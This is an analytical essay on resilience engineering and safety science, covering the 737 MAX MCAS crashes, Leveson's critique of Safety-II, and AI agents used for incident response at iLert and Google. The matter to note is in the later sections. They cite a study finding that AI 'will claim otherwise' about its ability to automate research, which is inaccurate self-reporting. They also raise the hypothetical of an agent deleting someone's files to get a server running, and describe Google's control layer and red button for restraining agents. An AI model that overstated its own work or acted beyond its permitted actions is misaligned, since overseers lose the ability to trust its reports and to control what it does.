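In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Woods applied this to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down on aircraft that were flying at a normal angle. It stopped after ten seconds and started again five seconds later for as long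 as the false readings continued. Before the first crash, the pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

Dekker and Woods call automation *strong* if it has the authority to act on its own, and *silent* if it gives people little indication of what it is doing or will do next. MCAS was both, so the pilots had trouble working out what was wrong and overcoming it.

Dekker and Woods argue that mismatches between model and world keep recurring in different forms, though they accept that standard methods could have dealt with this sensor. An engineer might see the case as a bad design that a second sensor would have fixed. It is also a poor example of surprise, because people had foreseen the disturbance even though the machine could not detect it. In 2015, someone at Boeing asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern.

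Testing does not necessarily reveal such mismatches in advance. In 2016 Woods coined the term *Doyle's catch* for a difficulty described by the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and rapid prototyping have become so good that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. Such a demonstration does not show whether the machine can cope with real conditions.

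Woods (2025) extended the argument to AI agents in a December talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He warned that more capable machines, given more authority, will do more damage when they misbehave, a danger he called "strong and wrong". He described the current direction of development as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". His proposed remedies include displays that show what software agents will do next, and tests of how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work. He drew partly on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. The talk is a statement of position, based mostly on older automation, and it reports no experiment on how language-model agents respond to surprises.

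Woods has not been entirely consistent about whether his claim covers all machines or only those built so far. In *Resilience is a Verb*, he called catching and repairing breakdowns "a fundamentally human capability", however much technology helps. Three years later, in the 2021 lecture, he said resilience engineering points to ways to build systems with graceful extensibility, including systems that use new autonomous capabilities.

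The more modest claim fits Woods's theory better. In it, finite resources and continuing change leave every unit, human or machine, with limits and an incomplete view. The crew of Comair flight 5191, for example, acted on the mistaken belief that they were on runway 22. Woods needs to show that machines are much worse than people at noticing when their model of the world is wrong and recovering from the error. That is an empirical claim, and the long record of brittle automation supports it only to the extent that new machines resemble the old ones.

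AI agents differ from MCAS, which had one source of information and one response. The server agent that checks whether another program still uses the old files can discover that its model was wrong before it deletes anything. In a 2021 post on outages, Surfing Complexity argued that engineers cannot write software that adapts to an entirely new kind of failure, because if they could, companies would not need people on call. That was a fair description of conventional programs, but it is no longer obviously true of software that can form and test a new diagnosis.

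An agent with access to contrary evidence may still use it badly. It might see signs that the files are still in use, dismiss them as a glitch and carry on, which would be a case of holding to an outdated approach. An organisation can start extra copies of an agent much faster than a hospital can call in surgeons, which is an advantage near saturation. But copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so they may add little to the comparison of different views that Woods considers necessary.

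Woods also borrowed Wiener's point that people, unlike machines, have a stake in the outcome. It is hard to say how much this matters apart from what an agent does. A more practical test would put the agent in a situation that looks familiar but where the usual repair causes harm, without telling it that anything is unusual. An agent that confidently applied the usual repair would be making the same kind of mistake as MCAS, however many other faults it could fix.

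## Safety engineers' objections to Safety-II

Hollnagel and Woods argue that organisations undervalue people's ability to adapt. Nancy Leveson replies that safety engineers have relied on this ability all along. She set out her objections in more than 100 pages in 2020 and later restated them in a shorter paper on health care. She agrees that people have to adapt, but argues that Safety-II misdescribes what engineers do and gives them little help in designing a hospital or an aircraft where people can adapt successfully.

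Engineers in her field start from *hazards*, which are system states that can lead to a loss. If a nurse can connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine, the patient may be seriously harmed. The best remedy is to make connectors that don't fit each other, because this eliminates the hazard. Requiring nurses to check every connection only makes the mistake rarer. She ranks spotting and reversing a wrong connection last, though she would often use it as well.

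*Safety-III* is her name for a version of this practice that draws on systems theory. She attributes accidents to inadequate control over a hazard, rather than to a chain of failures that starts with a root cause, as in older safety engineering. She looks for the reasons control was inadequate in the whole organisation, including its equipment, its managers and the feedback people get about their work. Like Hollnagel, she holds that an accident can emerge from interactions between parts that all work, but she would keep the ordinary analysis of parts and add systems methods to it.

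### Does anyone practise Safety-I?

According to Leveson, a purely reactive approach to safety has never prevailed in any industry. Hospitals, for example, sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. She also rejects Hollnagel's claim that engineers regard people as components that either work or fail. He cites no engineer who thinks this way, and in 40 years she has never met one who believed that designers could foresee everything.

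Haavik, an outside observer, partly agrees with her. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) notes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label "Safety-I", so the debate between the two has really had only one side.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) describe *centralised control*, a style of safety management in which an organisation decides centrally what is safe and then gets everyone to conform. They cite a questionnaire answered by 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60% reported doing tasks such as writing procedures, checking that people follow them, investigating accidents and auditing behaviour.

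That does sound like Safety-I, but it describes people who protect employees at work, and Leveson accuses Hollnagel of confusing their field with the design of safe aircraft and other products. The same professionals also carry out risk assessments and inspections to prevent accidents. So her objection holds against the claim that safety engineering merely reacts to accidents, but it is weaker against the claim that many organisations manage safety mainly through compliance. Lawton (2018) similarly argues in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* that Safety-I should not be dismissed just because the strategies hospitals adopt in its name can fall short of the systems thinking behind it.

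### What counts as going right

Leveson finds the phrase "goes right" too vague to guide a design. When patients enjoy their meals, or a hospital raises its profits by cutting staff, something has gone right for somebody, but neither makes patients safer, and the staff cuts may well endanger them. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste, so more goes right and more goes wrong at the same time. Hollnagel could avoid these examples by defining "right" as the absence of accidents, but then his claim that things going right matters more than things not going wrong would compare the absence of accidents with itself.

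This objection is a little unfair to Hollnagel, because in many of his cases the meaning of "going right" is clear enough. When the nurse leaves her trolley outside the isolation room, it means the patient gets the correct drug and the infection doesn't spread. The objection is more serious when goals conflict. If an AI agent deletes somebody's files to get a server running again, whether it succeeded depends on whether success includes keeping the data.

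Provan and colleagues have a better definition, in which safety is a system's ability to perform its purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons", which restores the reference to harm that Leveson wants. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, adds that writers on all three approaches say little about risk, and argues that risk analysis would help people choose between them. Risk analysis might also help a hospital decide which of its thousands of ordinary tasks to study.

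### The trouble with learning from success

Success can also mislead people. When somebody skips a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they may conclude that the step was unnecessary. Leveson draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the limits of safe behaviour and usually discover them only by crossing them. Staff used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how its operators worked, caused a patient to receive a massive overdose.

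Leveson gives a less dramatic case from a hospital, where a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no patient had suffered. But this was a new kind of operation that required the drug. Nobody had told her, and everyone involved thought someone else was responsible for it. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not make its absence easy to see. The drug was missed three times before investigators traced the causes. A study of the nurse's earlier successes would have suggested that leaving it out was harmless.

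Hollnagel could answer that he wants people to watch how work succeeds, which is different from counting successes. Someone watching the handover might have noticed that it depended on everyone already knowing which drugs were needed. But an observer who doesn't know what could go wrong can't easily tell a good adjustment from a lucky one.

Leveson overstates her case, however, when she says investigators already know why things usually go right, since engineers designed the equipment and trained the people to achieve that. Nobody designed or taught the arrangement in which a colleague stood at the door of an isolation room and read the medication record aloud. An investigator who knew only the official procedure would not have known how the ward was managing.

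### Control and adaptation together

Hollnagel claims that constraining variability also harms the good outcomes. Leveson answers with the example of the lock on an aircraft's cockpit door, which keeps out attackers. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used that lock to keep the captain out while he deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain. The lock prevented a rescue, which is the kind of harm Hollnagel has in mind. Leveson still thinks locked doors are right, because an attack from the cabin is much more likely than one by a pilot. Her argument holds even if constraints do some harm, provided designers compare that harm with the benefit.

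By then, Provan and colleagues had already moved towards this position. Their paper appeared online in November 2019, before either of Leveson's, and two of its authors, Woods and Dekker, are among the best-known advocates of adaptability. They propose *guided adaptability*, which builds on centralised control. The organisation keeps its plans and hazard analyses but expects people to depart from them, and prepares for this in four ways:

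- *Anticipation*: it looks for signs that safety margins are shrinking, and gives up some production when they are.
- *Readiness to respond*: it keeps spare resources and lets workers make decisions in real time without fear of punishment.
- *Synchronisation*: it keeps information moving between departments and outside companies, so that their actions fit together.
- *Proactive learning*: it finds out how people really do the work, and revises its plans to match.

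Safety staff would spend more time watching and learning from ordinary work, and less time judging whether people comply. This change answers the objection that Safety-II leaves everything to frontline workers. But it leaves open when to insist on the plan and when to support a departure from it, a question the paper raises at the start.

Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) explain in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* that hospitals face the same question. They are sympathetic to Safety-II and accept Leveson's point that a single label cannot cover all earlier safety research. They suggest standardising repetitive, predictable work, such as operations at a highly specialised clinic, and leaving more freedom to large teams and to staff treating patients with several illnesses. That is a sensible starting point, but one ward can contain both kinds of work, and even one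 infusion can need both a fixed dose limit and a flexible check.

Safety engineers also object that FRAM, Hollnagel's method for tracing how variations combine, can describe the work in detail but gives little guidance on what to change. Hollnagel advises analysts to "dampen" variability that is getting out of control, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that the established ways of doing so constrain behaviour, as Safety-I does.

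Hospitals also struggle to investigate all their adverse events, let alone the much larger number of ordinary days. Verhagen and colleagues suggest using incidents to choose which everyday work to examine. They mention a secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) around the time of surgery. When a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary could phone the doctors to ask whether they had intended it. This was not formally part of the job, so a hospital that automated the job from its written description would lose the check without knowing it had existed.

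Measurement is another problem. It seems odd to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events when its supporters say that such counts are a poor measure of safety. Verhagen and colleagues suggest assessing how well a hospital learns and responds, much as teachers assess a trainee's competence. This would be useful, but a hospital could improve at both without harming fewer patients, so somebody would still have to count adverse events.

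### Missing evidence on both sides

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, makes this criticism most bluntly. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or related approaches reduce injuries, and argued that they had no practical methods of their own apart from FRAM. Cooper cites a literature review that covered 472 publications on resilience engineering and did not report any that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Another cited review covered 46 works on safety management and concluded that there were no quantitative studies of whether resilience engineering works as a strategy.

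Cooper's article is a position paper that favours a competing approach, behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe one another and score how much of the behaviour they see is safe. Cooper calls it one of the most successful ideas in the history of the field. Some of the article's other arguments are poor. Cooper says that resilience engineering means operating as close as possible to the point of failure, and gives the example of deep-sea fishing captains who keep fishing as conditions worsen. Formal safety rules have halved deaths in that industry. But Woods and his co-authors recommend giving up production when margins shrink, which is the opposite of what those captains do. Cooper is attacking a straw man, as Leveson accuses Hollnagel of doing.

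Cooper's warning that a high success rate may still be terrible is a stronger objection. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. If 99.9% had survived, about 125,000 would have died. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the 9,999 successes in Hollnagel's example, although Hollnagel asks people to study them, not to be content with them.

The complaint about evidence holds despite the paper's weaknesses. Verhagen and colleagues also found few cases in which a Safety-II intervention had been developed, tested and evaluated, and say that researchers using FRAM often struggle to show that the work improved. They suggest that Safety-II may help to explain some earlier successes. In Michigan, for instance, a project with a checklist and a cart of supplies reduced bloodstream infections from catheters, and its teams had to adapt the checklist to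 their own units. But advocates of standard procedures could also cite this project as evidence, so it does not favour either explanation.

Since 2020, researchers have done more to answer Cooper's complaint about methods than the one about injuries. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (2022) studied short daily meetings as a way for staff to learn from ordinary work. Kojima, Kinoshita and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of improvement measures in reducing interruptions in a Japanese hospital pharmacy*, evaluated changes based partly on resilience engineering. By 2025 there were enough tools for a systematic review, *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*. Interruptions and staff experience are worth studying, but neither is a measure of injuries.

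Supporters of Safety-II can reply that the traditional methods have not done well in hospitals either. *Learning does not just happen* (2023) reports that the share of hospital patients who suffer an adverse event has stayed between 5 and 10% despite two decades of effort. Provan and colleagues say there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety. Leveson accepts that progress in health care has been slow, but concludes that hospitals need to adopt systems engineering. The flat rate is consistent with both explanations. Care might also have become safer despite the flat rate, if hospitals now treat sicker patients or detect more of the harm.

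Evidence for Leveson's remedy, Safety-III, is also at an early stage in hospitals, where she calls its first applications "very promising". Many industries, including aviation, run formal safety management systems, but de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026) undertook their review, *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, because it was unclear whether such systems could help patients. Leveson credits engineering for aviation's very low accident rate, while Hollnagel and his colleagues credit people's adjustments. Counts of how often pilots intervene would help settle this disagreement.

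Neither Hollnagel nor Dekker appears to have published a direct answer to Leveson or Cooper. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), which Rae and Provan helped write, criticizes theorists in the field for fighting each other with keynotes and editorials instead of competing through evidence. The personal divisions are shallower than the language suggests. Dekker and Leveson jointly answered a critic of the systems approach to patient safety in *The bad apple theory won't work* (2014).

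### What a rescue requires

Leveson and Hollnagel also agree that people are valuable because they are flexible. Leveson says that engineers leave people in systems to handle events nobody could specify in advance, and that the usual reason for replacing them is to save money or work faster. Her example is airlines that want to fly with one pilot, which the American aviation regulator has resisted on safety grounds. If she is right about her profession, few safety engineers would expect work to become safer just because a consistent machine had replaced a variable person.

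Her disagreement is with Hollnagel's statement that people can detect a problem and intervene before it becomes serious. She says this is true only if the design of the system lets them, and takes three conditions from Rasmussen:

- *Signs that something is wrong*: whoever is in control must be able to tell that a hazard, or something leading to one, exists.
- *Accurate information in time*: they must be able to find out the current state of the system while they can still prevent the loss. A nurse needs to learn of a bad reaction to a drug before it is too late to reverse.
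- *A means to intervene*: they must have some action available that would help, such as an override, an alternative drug or an "undo" button.

Her main example is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The reactors shut down after an earthquake, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the operators needed electricity to cool it. The plant's electrical supply equipment was in the basement, and the tsunami that followed the earthquake flooded it immediately.

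The operators had many signs that something was wrong. But in Leveson's account, the loss of power shut down the systems that would have shown them what was happening inside the reactors, and took away the equipment they needed to respond. They were highly trained and they tried, but the plant's design kept them from acting effectively. She believes modern hazard analysis can find flaws like this in advance, and designers can indeed imagine a basement flooding.

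Designing for an event nobody has imagined is harder. Leveson concedes that this may sometimes be impossible, but says designers can often provide general information about the state of a system and general ways to change it. People also create means no designer gave them. After the explosion in Taiwan, hospital staff used meeting rooms to cool patients' burns, and a young doctor ordered more ointment. They still needed running water and suppliers who could deliver. The conditions therefore depend partly on design and partly on what people can make of their surroundings, and Leveson says too little about what people can make of them.

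Leveson says that software, like people, needs information that a hazard exists and some available action before it can respond. MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, could intervene but had no accurate information once its only sensor failed. Provan and colleagues, by contrast, state that "people, and only people" can adapt to a changing world, but they offer no test of any machine to support this.

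For an AI agent repairing a server, the conditions might be an error log, an up-to-date list of the programs using each file, and permission to restore a file it has moved. An agent that may only follow a handbook can do little to intervene, however good its model is. Meeting the conditions would not make an agent adaptable, since it could still misread the log or ignore the list. But if a company gives its engineers full access to a failing server and its agent a single restart command, the engineers' better record will mostly be due to their greater access. A fair comparison of people and agents has to give both the same information and tools.

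## The case that AI agents can adapt

Some engineers who keep large computer services running would dispute Provan and colleagues' claim that only people can adapt. They work in *incident response*, the job of diagnosing and ending outages. Companies already use AI agents for this work on live problems.

Supporters of the view that AI agents can adapt accept much of what Woods says about older automation, but argue that agents are different. An agent can read an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause, try a repair, check whether it worked and, if it didn't, try something else. They add that agents work faster than people and don't get tired, and that operators can run as many copies as a crisis requires. Most of these supporters work for companies that build or sell such agents.

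### One outage, step by step

Birol Yildiz runs iLert, which sells incident-response software. In a podcast interview, SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, he described an outage of iLert's status pages, which are public web pages where a company's customers can see whether its service is working and how quickly it responds.

iLert had hired an outside firm to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The firm found that an attacker might be able to reach internal systems through the component that collects figures for the status pages. Engineers closed the hole with a network rule that stopped this component from contacting other internal systems. But the rule was too broad and also cut the component off from its own database, so the figures stopped updating.

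Suppose iLert had a *runbook*, a written recovery procedure, that said to restart the component whenever the figures stopped updating. Restarting it would not have helped, because the network rule would still have been in place. Yildiz points out that nobody would have written a runbook for a security fix that went wrong in this way. A program following the runbook would have run out of instructions and called an engineer.

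An agent would start with only the complaint that "metrics" had stopped working. Several of iLert's systems involve metrics, so it would first have to find the right one. It would list the running services, search for likely names, and try other searches if those failed. It would then read the logs of the likely candidates and find one that repeatedly failed to reach a database.

Next the agent would need a hypothesis about what was blocking the connection. Recent changes are a common cause of outages, so it would look through the latest deployments and code changes, reading the code where the description was unclear, until it found the new network rule. If that rule was the cause, allowing the database connection should bring the figures back. Someone would have to make the change and check whether the figures updated. If they did not, the agent would return to the logs with that explanation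 ruled out.

iLert gives its agent access to the logs and code changes, but does not prescribe these steps.

Undoing the latest change is usually a low-risk way to end an outage, but here it would have reopened the security hole. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes practice at Google, where site reliability engineering (SRE) is the name for the work of keeping services running. It warns that when many changes go out in quick succession, returning to an earlier version can similarly remove a security fix made in the meantime. An agent that checked only whether the figures were updating would accept either repair.

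The story illustrates the argument well but doesn't test it. Yildiz mostly described what the agent would do in such a case, and did not say how long it took to diagnose this one. A person at iLert also stays involved in every repair.

### Reasoning models against runbooks

Yildiz argues more broadly that *reasoning models*, language models trained to work through a problem before answering, are most useful in novel incidents, where runbooks help least. Hollnagel similarly argues that written instructions for complex work always have gaps.

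iLert ran into the same limits when it tried to instruct its agent. Early versions had more than a thousand lines of instructions describing the usual path to a diagnosis. The company has since found that newer models often choose their steps better than its engineers can, so it now concentrates on stating the goal and providing the tools. Yildiz told SE Radio that iLert was still experimenting with this approach.

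The agent also keeps notes on how a customer's systems behave in practice. It might record that a service reaches its limits at midnight, when scheduled jobs run, and sometimes crashes. Engineers often know such things without writing them down, so an agent that had only the service's official description would miss them.

The reliability engineer Niall Murphy, who has less of a stake in the answer, listed reasons for and against believing in an AI reliability engineer in the conference talk *What do we do, now that we're happy?* (Murphy, 2025). One reason in favor is Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that says a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance requiring different responses. A runbook contains a fixed number of responses, while an agent that can combine ordinary commands has far more. However, the agent may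 not choose a suitable response even when one is available.

Murphy also suspects that engineers, like most people, overestimate how safe their own speciality is from automation. One objection he cites is that 95% accuracy is not good enough over repeated trials. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step recovery without an error only about 36% of the time.

That calculation assumes the agent never corrects itself. If it notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing successfully rises to about 82%. The supporters' case therefore depends heavily on how often agents notice their own mistakes, and also on whether those mistakes can be reversed. An agent that deletes the wrong database may notice at once and still be unable to restore it.

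Yildiz says iLert's agent can recover from a wrong hypothesis as it receives more evidence, but that the company is still working on making it able to back out and start again once it is stuck. Woods would describe an agent stuck in this way as holding to an outdated approach.

Practitioners had not settled the matter by March 2026, when Nash and Ostrow (2026) invited engineers to discuss which uses were practical and which were "vaporware" in the conference session *AI in SRE*. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein objects that diagnosis is only part of the job, since responders also have to coordinate with one another.

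### How Google builds its agents

Google has published a more detailed account than iLert. It is also an interested party, since it sells AI models and cloud services. Its agent, AI Operator, is meant to respond first to an alert. It runs several investigations in parallel, chooses a *mitigation* (an action that ends the harm to users, whether or not it fixes the cause), and waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the agent stops. Otherwise it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it cannot find the cause, or the situation is outside its safe limits, it hands the incident to an engineer along with everything it has found.

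The agent learns to investigate from examples of what people did in past incidents. Records of a human response are usually scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands, so Google built a system that assembles them into a timeline of actions and the hypotheses behind those actions. When an engineer reports that an incident is over, the system suggests what ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google uses these confirmed answers to judge the agent.

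Every night, Google tests the agent on a changing set of recent real incidents. A second language model grades the agent's reasoning, and a conventional program checks the final answer, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the confirmed one. For example, "roll back" isn't enough, because the agent has to name the program and the version.

Exact matching keeps vague answers from passing, but it is not well suited to testing improvisation, because the program would mark a different repair wrong even if it would have worked equally well. People have also already solved these incidents, so they test the agent on something new only if the examples it learned from did not include closely similar ones.

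AI Operator cannot make repairs directly. It sends each request to a separate software layer, which offers only a limited list of actions and turns the request into an exact plan. The layer rehearses the plan without changing anything, confirms that there is an open incident, and checks whether another action is already under way. If the request is to move traffic away from a failing group of servers, the layer first checks that the other groups have room for it. Engineers can also halt all agents at once with a "red button".

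How much the agent may do without approval depends on its level of autonomy:

- *Level 0*: people investigate and make the repair.
- *Level 1*: software investigates, but a person decides what to do and does it.
- *Level 2*: software can also carry out the repair once a person approves it.
- *Level 3*: software acts alone in well-defined situations, and people handle novel ones.
- *Level 4*: software manages the whole incident, including incidents that no simple procedure covers, and changes its strategy as it sees the results.

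Level 4 is close to *improvised recovery*, which means getting work back on course in a way that no procedure or program specified. AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. An agent moves up a level only after performing well against answers that engineers have confirmed.

Most of the results Papapanagiotou and colleagues report come from level 1. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about an incident's cause shortened the average time to mitigation by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident shortened it by roughly 44%, though only for the kinds of incident they support. In both cases a person made the repair. AI Operator itself has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no success rate. They show one incident that it misdiagnosed and failed to mitigate.

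Another Google tool, Detectr, is more relevant to surprise. Engineers tend to add conventional alarms after something has gone wrong, so these alarms mainly detect the kinds of failure that engineers have already seen. Detectr reads complaints on social media, support channels and forums, and groups the ones that seem to describe the same problem. It has been the main source of warning for many outages, and Google credits it with sparing customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. It helps with the first of Leveson's conditions for a rescue, a sign that something is wrong.

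Google says it wants agents to handle routine, predictable incidents so that engineers can concentrate on novel ones. This seems to be the reverse of Yildiz's argument, but the two are compatible if investigating and acting require different amounts of trust. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the head of its reliability teams says the company wants very broad use of AI in investigation, which doesn't change the running service. He wants a person involved in repairs and describes the actions available to agents as fairly limited. The companies' practice is therefore much stronger evidence that agents can help diagnose unfamiliar problems than that they can be left to fix them.

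### Extra capacity in a surge

People on call have to wake up, find a laptop and work out what is happening. iLert wants its agent to finish a diagnosis within four minutes of an alert. Its more demanding customers usually have someone acknowledge an alert within two minutes, and Yildiz allows another two for that person to reach a computer at three in the morning. He estimates that people usually need 10 to 45 minutes to find the cause, or up to an hour in complex cases involving 10 to 30 people.

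These are a vendor's estimates. iLert does not measure how long diagnosis takes without its agent, and the agent sometimes needs ten minutes. The company also cannot reliably measure how often the diagnosis is right, because customers rarely press the feedback button.

Agents can become saturated, like Woods's other units, even though they do not tire during a long night. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and it may lose track or invent things as the record of an investigation grows. For this reason, Google keeps the text at each step to a minimum. iLert often gives large log searches to a second agent, so that only the useful findings reach the first.

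The strongest advantage of AI agents is that a company can start more of them when demand rises. Suppose four engineers are on call and each takes half an hour to investigate an alert, so together they can investigate eight an hour. If a network fault sets off 40 alerts in an hour, the engineers alone would have 32 left at the end of it. Ten agents that each need ten minutes per alert could investigate 60 an hour, which is enough to keep up. Unlike the staff that the emergency team borrowed in the earlier example, these agents do not leave another team short.

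The engineers may still be saturated. If they must approve every repair and each check takes ten minutes, four engineers can approve only 24 an hour, which leaves 16 repairs waiting. Grouping alerts that share a cause would help, and iLert uses a cheaper model for this. The company could also let agents make minor repairs alone, but a repair that is safe on a quiet day can be dangerous in a surge. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may overload the rest. When Google's control layer detects higher risk, it sends the agent's request to an engineer for approval. That is sensible, but agents may then need the most approvals during a surge, when engineers have the least time to review them.

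Extra agents also need computers to run on. Murphy warns of greater reliance during instability on central platforms that respond in correlated ways. If the outage affects the company's AI provider, the company may lose all its extra agents at once, and the provider's other customers will lose theirs too.

Running several agents in parallel also helps less when their failures are correlated. Suppose one agent finds the cause of an outage 60% of the time. If four agents' results were independent, at least one would find the cause about 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If none of the copies can find the cause of 30% of outages, and each copy still succeeds 60% of the time overall, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is only about 70%. A fifth or sixth copy would add almost nothing. A person who thinks differently might add more, even with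 a lower average success rate.

The company would also need a way to tell which of the four diagnoses was right. Agents can compare hypotheses in parallel without harming the service, but they can't safely try four different repairs on it at once.

### From hard problems to running systems

Agents can solve some problems for which nobody has given them a solution. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how its Co-Scientist agent, without seeing the answer, reached a scientific insight that would have saved a scientist's team years. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reports that agents working on their own complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

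People are still needed, however, even in the companies that build the agents. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes required a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development as a whole had not accelerated significantly, and that people remained involved even as AI automated some parts of it.

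The 88% figure is compatible with a large contribution from AI, because a change can need a person even if AI wrote all of it. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Steering could also mean either rescuing a stuck agent or telling it what to build, and only the first would count against its ability to adapt.

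*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives clearer evidence of difficulty with open-ended research. It tested whether agents could invent a method of training AI models as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise" when asked whether it can automate this research. That trait is worrying in an agent that checks its own work at the end of its recovery loop, and it is a good reason for iLert to give the checking to a separate agent.

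Supporters who apply any of these results to incident response have to assume that skill on hard tasks carries over to surprises in running systems. Even within software work, skill carries over unevenly. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model.

Live systems pose difficulties that a research task may not. An agent given a hard research problem knows there is a problem to solve, but a surprise in a live system may look like a routine fault. A failed repair can also take down a service that was still partly working, whereas a failed proof can be discarded. The service keeps changing while the agent investigates, so a diagnosis that was right ten minutes ago may be out of date. Researchers can test how agents handle some of these difficulties by breaking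 a system without telling the agent what they broke.

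## How often people rescue the work

Analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some companies treat this figure as a reason to take pilots out of aircraft. In 2016 Uber, which was planning a flying taxi service, called pilot error a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that the safest option was full autonomy as soon as possible. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 study for NASA, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues object that Uber assumed people make flying less safe.

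The 80% figure doesn't show whether removing pilots would reduce accidents, because it covers only flights that ended in one. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year and pilots' errors cause 80 of them. Removing pilots without a replacement would raise the total to 520 if they also prevent 500 accidents a year, but lower it to 50 if they prevent only 30.

The figure may also be too high. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that pilots are often the last line of defence. This makes it easy for accident investigators to blame them in hindsight, a practice that resilience engineers criticize.

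### NASA's search for successes

Airlines and regulators collect a lot of data on errors but very little on what crews do to keep flights safe. Holbrook and colleagues looked for ways to fill this gap, but they did not try to count how often people prevent accidents.

Researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at an American airport and asked each to describe a specific unplanned event. Many of the adjustments were small, such as changing speed to accommodate another aircraft. Some pilots told others on the shared radio frequency that they had hit a bird. This extra work did not help their own flight, but it warned the crew behind them and the airport.

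The team also questioned 12 tower controllers, who averaged 33 years' experience. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified. Ten said they improvised on standard procedures at least daily, but only five said they invented new workarounds that often. These are self-reports from a small group, and the researchers had given the controllers a presentation on resilience engineering beforehand. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what went well, and they saw adapting to routine disturbances as simply their job.

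Because interviews depend on memory, the team also looked for adjustments in flight-recorder data. They took 500 flights that were going too fast when they descended to 1,000 feet and 500 that were not. They trained a machine-learning program to identify which earlier patterns tended to lead to the excess speed. Then they searched the second group for moments when the program's risk estimate rose and then fell, which would suggest that the pilot had acted to reduce the risk.

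Holbrook and colleagues describe two such flights, one in which the pilot selected a lower speed and one in which the pilot slowed the descent. Both actions look like real corrections, but the study does not report how many of the 500 flights contained one. Neither flight was close to an accident. Correcting speed is part of basic flight training, and a crew that is still too fast can usually abandon the landing and try again.

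Another analysis covered when crews check the rudder and other control surfaces, which they must do before takeoff but can time as they like. In 48.8% of 980 departures from Barcelona, crews did this at the same right-angle turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. The researchers suggest that crews at this turn could see the queue and judge how long they had. If so, choosing that moment was an adjustment in Hollnagel's sense, but it did not rescue anything.

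Holbrook and colleagues concluded that flight data can show what crews did, but that researchers need to ask the crews why. They recommended that NASA define safety by the presence of desired behaviour as well as the absence of undesired behaviour. They also warned against judging behaviour by its outcome. Abandoning a takeoff is safer in some situations and more dangerous in others, so counting abandoned takeoffs would not show how often crews rescued a flight.

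The same caution applies to a figure they cite from earlier research. Many airports publish arrival procedures that set the route, altitudes and speeds for the descent. In an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4% fully matched the published route and altitudes, even when allowed to deviate by 300 feet in altitude and a mile to either side.

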